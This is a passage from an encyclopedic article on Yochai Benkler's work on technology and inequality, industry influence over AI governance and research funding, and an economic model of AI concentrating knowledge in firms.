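Benkler objected that these theories treat technology as a natural force and markets as a roughly accurate measure of what each worker contributes. On that view, governments can do little more than pay for education or tax the winners. He pointed out that inequality had developed differently in countries with the same technology, which the theories could not easily explain. He also thought they made existing inequality look inevitable.

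Other economists, many of them sympathetic to unions, attribute inequality to political decisions that weakened workers' bargaining power, such as letting the minimum wage lose value. Benkler agreed that these decisions mattered, but objected that this account left almost no role for technology. He took a counterexample from the political theorist Langdon Winner, about a manufacturer who chose machines to gain power over workers. Cyrus McCormick brought in moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate so that he could break the iron moulders' union.

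Benkler's alternative begins by defining technology as "congealed practical knowledge embedded in material culture". By "material culture" he meant physical things and the ways people use them, rather than ideas alone. For example, economists had worked out much of modern finance theory by the mid-1970s, but bankers could not use it widely until the early 1980s, when personal computers and spreadsheets let them do the calculations behind many company takeovers and complex debts.

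"Congealed" describes how technology changes over time. People shape it through their choices and could have shaped it differently. Once it is in use, it makes some things easier and others harder, and years of investment make it difficult to change. It therefore limits what people can do in the short term, but politics can redirect it in the long term. Benkler thought this was why people fight so hard over its design.

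Barcodes illustrate both halves of the argument. They gave large shops such an advantage over small grocers that retail chains grew in many countries. But Benkler, citing Bartholomew Watson's research, reported that the chains divided the gains differently from country to country. In the United States, retailers such as Walmart squeezed both their workers and their suppliers. In Denmark and Germany, retailers shared the gains with both. Workers in Britain and France also benefited, but suppliers lost out as retailers took over more of the supply chain. Watson traced these differences to the political alliances that retailers needed in each country to deal with labour law and local planning rules.

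The comparison is good evidence that one technology can have different economic results. It is less useful for measuring how much technology matters by itself, since all these countries adopted barcodes.

Benkler's other main example was factory robots. German manufacturers used more of them than American ones, but he wrote that employment in those industries had not fallen in Germany as it had in the United States. He cited research by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, and credited the role that German law gives unions. His account makes the German record sound better than it was. Dauth and colleagues found that robots did reduce manufacturing employment, because manufacturers created fewer new jobs rather than laying workers off, and that new service jobs offset the loss. Benkler himself noted that hiring had slowed, but he thought German institutions had at least given workers a generation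 to adapt.

They might also affect which robots companies build. German firms were developing "cobots", robots that work alongside people. Benkler expected American companies to prefer robots that replace workers, because managers and shareholders had more power there. He expected the same in Japan, because its population was ageing and it resisted immigration. Whichever design prevailed would change workers' bargaining power elsewhere, but he did not say which one would.

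Benkler's idea of institutions included social norms, management routines and unthinking habits as well as law. He gave a separate role to ideology, the ideas through which people understand the world and decide what is valuable. For example, household appliances, access to the contraceptive pill and new laws against discrimination helped more married American women take paid work in the 1960s and 1970s, but Benkler thought an account limited to machines and laws would miss the struggle over what people believed about women and the family.

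In the essays, Benkler also revised his own position. He had spent much of his career on subjects such as free software and open radio spectrum. Campaigners for these and similar causes had often believed that winning a battle over technical design could do more for people's independence than winning one over labour law. Benkler wrote that the past decade had made him "more skeptical of this stronger claim on behalf of technology". He still thought design mattered, but only together with law and other forms of power.

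Benkler still supported the commons. In the last essay, he criticised American socialists for reviving old plans to nationalise industries without asking how technology would affect them. He saw more promise in experiments such as cooperatively owned online platforms and the Barcelona city government's support for cooperative businesses. These experiments were small, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to turn them into a national programme.

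### Justice and the history of capitalism

Benkler continued this work in *A Political Economy of Justice* (2022), a collection he edited with Danielle Allen, Rebecca Henderson, Leah Downey and Josh Simons. Its contributors discuss what a just economy would look like and how to move towards one. Benkler's chapter, "Power and Productivity", develops the account of institutions, ideology and technology from his 2018 essays.

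His next book, *The Global Origins of Capitalism*, has been delayed. The bookseller Bookshelf lists it at 800 pages, with a publication date of 4 May 2026, while Lehmanns expected it around July. Harvard Law School now lists it as forthcoming from Oxford University Press in 2027. The publisher plans to make it free to read online.

According to the description on Bookshelf, Benkler begins with the founding of Baghdad in the eighth century and treats the city as the first major centre of an early form of capitalism, in a network that carried goods, people, technologies and institutions across half the globe. In his account, capitalism then developed gradually over a thousand years before rapidly taking over most of human life. This history is much longer and less European than one that starts with the factories of eighteenth-century Britain.

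Benkler's central argument is that production and trade have always involved power, which most economists came to treat as secondary. New technologies made new kinds of production possible, but they also put people out of work and led to migration and conflict. Finance made the first capitalist states the most powerful in the world and also brought recurring booms and crashes. He tries to explain why every attempt to tame this system has so far failed, and ends with what he sees as the collapse of the economic order that has prevailed since the 1970s. In 2006 he hoped cheap computers would make it easier for societies to put their political values ahead of the market, and he now searches a thousand years of history for the obstacles to this.

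## Industry influence and the rules for AI, 2019–2026

### The *Nature* column

In May 2019 Benkler applied his ideas about power to artificial intelligence in *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, a short column for the journal *Nature*. A Berkman Klein Center notice with the same title quotes its main points. Benkler called companies' input into the future of AI essential, but he objected to their power to frame research on how their systems affect society and the moral judgement of those effects.

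Framing here means deciding which questions people ask. A company that sells face recognition to the police, for example, would prefer research on making the software equally accurate for everyone to research on whether the police should use it. Even if the researchers are honest and their results are correct, the company gains if nobody studies the question that threatens its sales. Benkler made a similar argument about radio in 1997, when he wrote that the owner of a network decides which options its users have.

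Benkler wanted the public to fund more independent research rather than rely on industry to fund it without corrupting it. He wrote that organisations working to make AI fair and beneficial must be "publicly funded, subject to peer review and transparent to ...". He also wanted governments to make companies share enough data for outsiders to hold the companies to account. According to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019), he proposed keeping the data in protected databases for suitably insulated, publicly funded researchers. He also wanted strict limits on industry's part in policy panels.

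Benkler's examples of industry influence included Facebook's funding of an AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich and Google's short-lived AI ethics board. The European Union was having a similar dispute. In April 2019 the European Commission published AI ethics guidelines written by a group of 52 experts, many of them from industry. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that he had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He wrote that the group dropped the term partly because its industry members insisted. He called the result "ethics washing", meaning talk about ethics that serves to delay binding law.

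Benkler also told *Wired* that governments had to "rediscover their own sense of purpose" as a counterweight to industry, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How Tech Companies Are Shaping the Rules Governing AI*. His proposals depend on this, because only governments could provide the money and force companies to share data.

### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

Benkler's most important American example was a research programme on fairness in AI that Amazon co-sponsored with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research in American universities. The Star's *Amazon's role in co-sponsoring research on fairness in AI draws mixed reaction* (2019) put the total at $20 million over three years. Some researchers welcomed the attention to the subject, but others saw a conflict of interest for anyone who might have to study the products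 of Amazon or its competitors.

In *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2019), the National Science Foundation (NSF) said it expected to spend $7.6 million on six to nine projects in the first round and that Amazon would have no part in choosing them. In its reply to Benkler, which AIwire printed, the NSF added that the results would be open to all. Amazon's staff could advise a project only if the researchers agreed, and the researchers were not to give Amazon anything they did not intend to share widely. The agency also argued that such partnerships give university researchers practical problems to work on and help train students.

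In VentureBeat's article *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research?*, a researcher named Weber said that Amazon was benefiting from the prestige of the NSF's peer review and would do better to give the agency the money outright.

The NSF's safeguards are a good response to the fear that Amazon would pick friendly researchers, but a weaker one to Benkler's point about framing. The call for proposals gave the programme's goal as trustworthy AI systems that people would readily accept and use. A computer scientist was expected to lead each project, and every project had to produce something new in computing. A sociologist who wanted to ask whether a city should use such a system at all would have struggled to qualify. But this is weak evidence of Amazon's influence, because the NSF's computer science division helped run the programme and might have set the same conditions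 without a sponsor.

The programme funded 21 projects in its first two years, according to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*. Comparing their questions and findings with those of projects the NSF funded alone would test Benkler's claim better than examining the programme's terms.

### The Berkman Klein Center's own funding

When Benkler wrote the column, he co-directed a centre that was studying AI ethics with money from technology investors. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund began in January 2017 with $27 million. GeekWire reported that Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a Microsoft board member, and the Omidyar Network, founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar, each gave $10 million, together nearly three-quarters of the total. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta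 gave $1 million each.

The Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab together received $5.9 million in the first round of grants. They planned to work on the quality of news and information, criminal justice and self-driving cars. The Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* quotes Urs Gasser, then the executive director, and does not mention Benkler. As a co-director, Benkler shared responsibility for accepting the money, but there is no sign that he ran this project.

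Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the Media Lab, criticised the fund in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, a 2019 article in The Intercept. Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted voluntary principles and technical fixes to avoid legal limits on their products, and that universities made this strategy respectable.

The main example concerned a California bill that abolished cash bail and expanded the use of software to help decide who should stay in jail before trial. The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded, drafted a statement on the bill in late 2018. Ochigame and colleagues thought courts should not use such software at all, but the draft set out minimum requirements for using it responsibly. The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down" the lab's objections, but the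 lab remained a member.

This is a clear case of framing, and Ochigame supports it with internal emails, but the account comes from the side that lost the argument. The final statement did acknowledge that many experts opposed jailing anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. None of the big companies in the Partnership sold bail software, so the episode does not show them protecting a product. Ochigame mainly criticized MIT and the Partnership and said little about the research done at Benkler's Center.

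The Berkman Klein Center has also taken money directly from companies. Its *Past Support* lists Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft among former donors, without dates or amounts. The Center reported in its *Funding & Support Policies*, last updated in December 2024, that corporate gifts had never exceeded 10 per cent of its annual budget and that it no longer had any, though Hoffman was still a donor. Companies and individuals give on the understanding that the Center owes them no particular results.

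The Center would not meet the standard in Benkler's column, since most of its money comes from foundations and private donors rather than the public. That does not make his argument wrong. He criticised the industry openly while the Center was receiving this money, so the funding evidently did not silence him, but he had the job security of a tenured professor. The funding's effect on younger researchers, or on which projects the Center chose, is harder to judge.

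### Studies of industry capture

Benkler worried about what scholars call industry capture, in which those who should study or regulate an industry come to serve its interests. His evidence in 2019 was a handful of recent cases, and researchers have since tried to study the problem more systematically.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. They counted something as regulatory capture only if a policy harmed the public interest and industry influence had brought it about. A company that successfully lobbies for a good law has not captured anyone. These were the channels of influence that the experts mentioned most often:

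| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and meet policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence what academics study, or promote chosen researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or selectively release information | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from policymakers' respect for them | 7 |
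| Media capture | Influence journalists and news coverage | 7 |

Agenda-setting is close to what Benkler meant by framing, and academic capture is the danger he saw in industry funding. Most of the experts feared weak or absent rules more than the older problem of big companies seeking strict rules to keep out competitors. Yet most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviewers showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence, which may have prompted some answers. They also did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The counts therefore reflect what informed outsiders believed in early 2024 and do not measure how much influence companies had.

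In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for such influence in the news. They listed 27 methods, including lobbying, political donations, breaking existing laws and paying for research, and searched for them in 100 articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. For the other 75, the team started with 24,629 search results from the months around three international AI summits held between 2023 and 2025, kept only Reuters stories, narrowed those to 181 by reading the titles, and took a sample.

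Two people labelled each article separately and then discussed their differences. At first they agreed completely on 21 articles, partly on 44, and not at all on 35. Because they disagreed so often, the final figures depend heavily on the discussions. The team ended with 249 instances in 89 articles.

The results also depended on which articles were studied. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. For the "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent. The Reuters sample is the better guide to ordinary news coverage, because the researchers had deliberately gathered stories about capture for their own collection. Neither measures how common lobbying is, since most of it goes unreported.

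Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how much capture occurs or whether these methods changed any rules. By the stricter definition in the 2024 study, their 249 instances are examples of possible influence, and some may have done no harm. They found the argument that regulation stifles innovation in 16 articles and treated it as a way of justifying capture, though the argument might be correct in a particular case. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency is stronger than the counts can support.

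The results partly support Benkler's argument. Attempts to shape knowledge or public debate appeared in 55 articles, although this category also includes advertising and exaggerated claims about products. The results offer less support for his remedy. Birhane and colleagues found governments repeating the industry's arguments, especially about competitiveness, and officials who owned shares in companies they were supposed to regulate. If governments already see AI as the industry does, public money may not produce independent research.

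Private money does not rule out independence, since some of the industry's harshest critics depend partly on fortunes made in technology. Birhane and colleagues presented their paper at an academic conference on fairness and accountability. The fund behind the Center's AI work had helped to start the conference, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft had sponsored it. Birhane's laboratory has a grant from the Omidyar Group, and Omidyar also funds *The Intercept*.

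In Europe, companies now help write the rules themselves. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets general requirements, and private standards bodies work out many of the technical details. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it has met the matching legal requirement. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Huawei, IBM and Oracle were deeply involved in this work, and that independent experts and civil society groups were outnumbered. The Observatory is not neutral, since it campaigns against corporate lobbying, but Benkler wanted to limit industry's role on just this kind of panel. The Act itself is less favourable to the companies. It bans several uses of AI, including social scoring, which Metzinger had wanted among the red lines.

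### Expertise, data and outside evaluators

The main practical objection to Benkler's proposals is that companies have most of the expertise and data. Officials who keep engineers off a panel may write rules that are useless or impossible to follow. For this reason, Wei and colleagues thought some industry participation was unavoidable and desirable.

Benkler had partly answered this by calling companies' input essential. He wanted them to advise and supply data, but not control the questions or conclusions. He also thought governments were well placed to demand the data because people, particularly European regulators, increasingly distrusted large technology companies.

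Benkler's plan deals better with access to data than with the shortage of independent expertise. Someone must interpret the data that companies hand over, and the people best able to do so often work for those companies. Public research funding can train others, but slowly. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise inside government and giving academics access to computing power as well as data, which would partly address the shortage.

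By late 2026, two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had begun voluntarily giving access to outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Both companies kept some power to redact what the evaluators publish.

These arrangements fall short of what Benkler proposed in 2019, although he did not make this comparison. Redaction limits what civil society can see. The companies choose the evaluators and agree the terms with them, and no law requires the companies to keep providing access, so a company could cut off an evaluator whose findings threatened its business. The evaluators are also private organisations, not the publicly funded researchers Benkler wanted.

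### AI and the concentration of power

Benkler's public record on AI since 2019 is thin. Harvard Law School lists capitalism, not AI, as the subject of his current work. His clearest recent connection with AI is an event at Harvard on 14 April 2026, where he talked with the economist Zoë Hitzig about an argument she had made. Hitzig is a former OpenAI researcher who had written about her decision to leave the company. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI and the Concentration of Power* lists Benkler as the moderator.

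She had developed it with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) begins with Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. Hayek argued that planners could never gather all the knowledge they needed, because it was scattered among millions of people and much of it was hard to put into words. A shop manager, for example, may know from experience what the neighbourhood will buy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that powerful AI could record such knowledge and let a head office process far more of it.

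Their model has a local entrepreneur and a headquarters, and two assets, which could be a shop and the knowledge needed to run it. Neither asset is worth anything without the other. Each side decides how much effort to invest, and they then divide the profit by bargaining. If the entrepreneur owns both assets, effort is worthwhile up to the point where

½V + ½g = c

Here V is what a little more effort adds to the joint profit, g is what it adds to the profit the entrepreneur could make alone, and c is its cost. The entrepreneur gets ½V because the two sides share the joint profit, and ½g because someone who could do better alone can bargain for more.

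Suppose the headquarters owns the shop but cannot separate the knowledge from the entrepreneur. The entrepreneur can no longer leave and run the shop alone, so g disappears and the entrepreneur makes less effort. The headquarters makes no more effort than before, because the shop is worthless to it without the knowledge. Local ownership therefore leaves the two better off in total. Once AI can record the knowledge, the headquarters can own both assets and gains a similar reason to invest. This removes the reason local ownership was always better, and the better owner is now whichever side's effort adds more.

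A headquarters can also handle knowledge from only a limited number of local businesses at once. AI would raise that limit, so more knowledge and control could move to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and warn that political power could become more centralised too.

In slides for a 2025 workshop, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson considered several objections. Some knowledge may be too rare or too physical for AI to learn, AI might help local businesses as much as headquarters, and competition law could stop very large firms from forming. Their early evidence includes growing concentration in retail, finance and utilities, which fits the prediction but does not show that AI is the cause. Barcodes, for instance, had already helped retail chains grow, as Benkler described in 2018.

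The argument also matters for Benkler's theory of peer production, which assumes that volunteers know their own skills better than an employer does. If AI can gather that knowledge for employers, peer production loses some of this advantage. Volunteer projects could also use AI to match people with tasks, but they would need access to it on terms that a few companies did not control.
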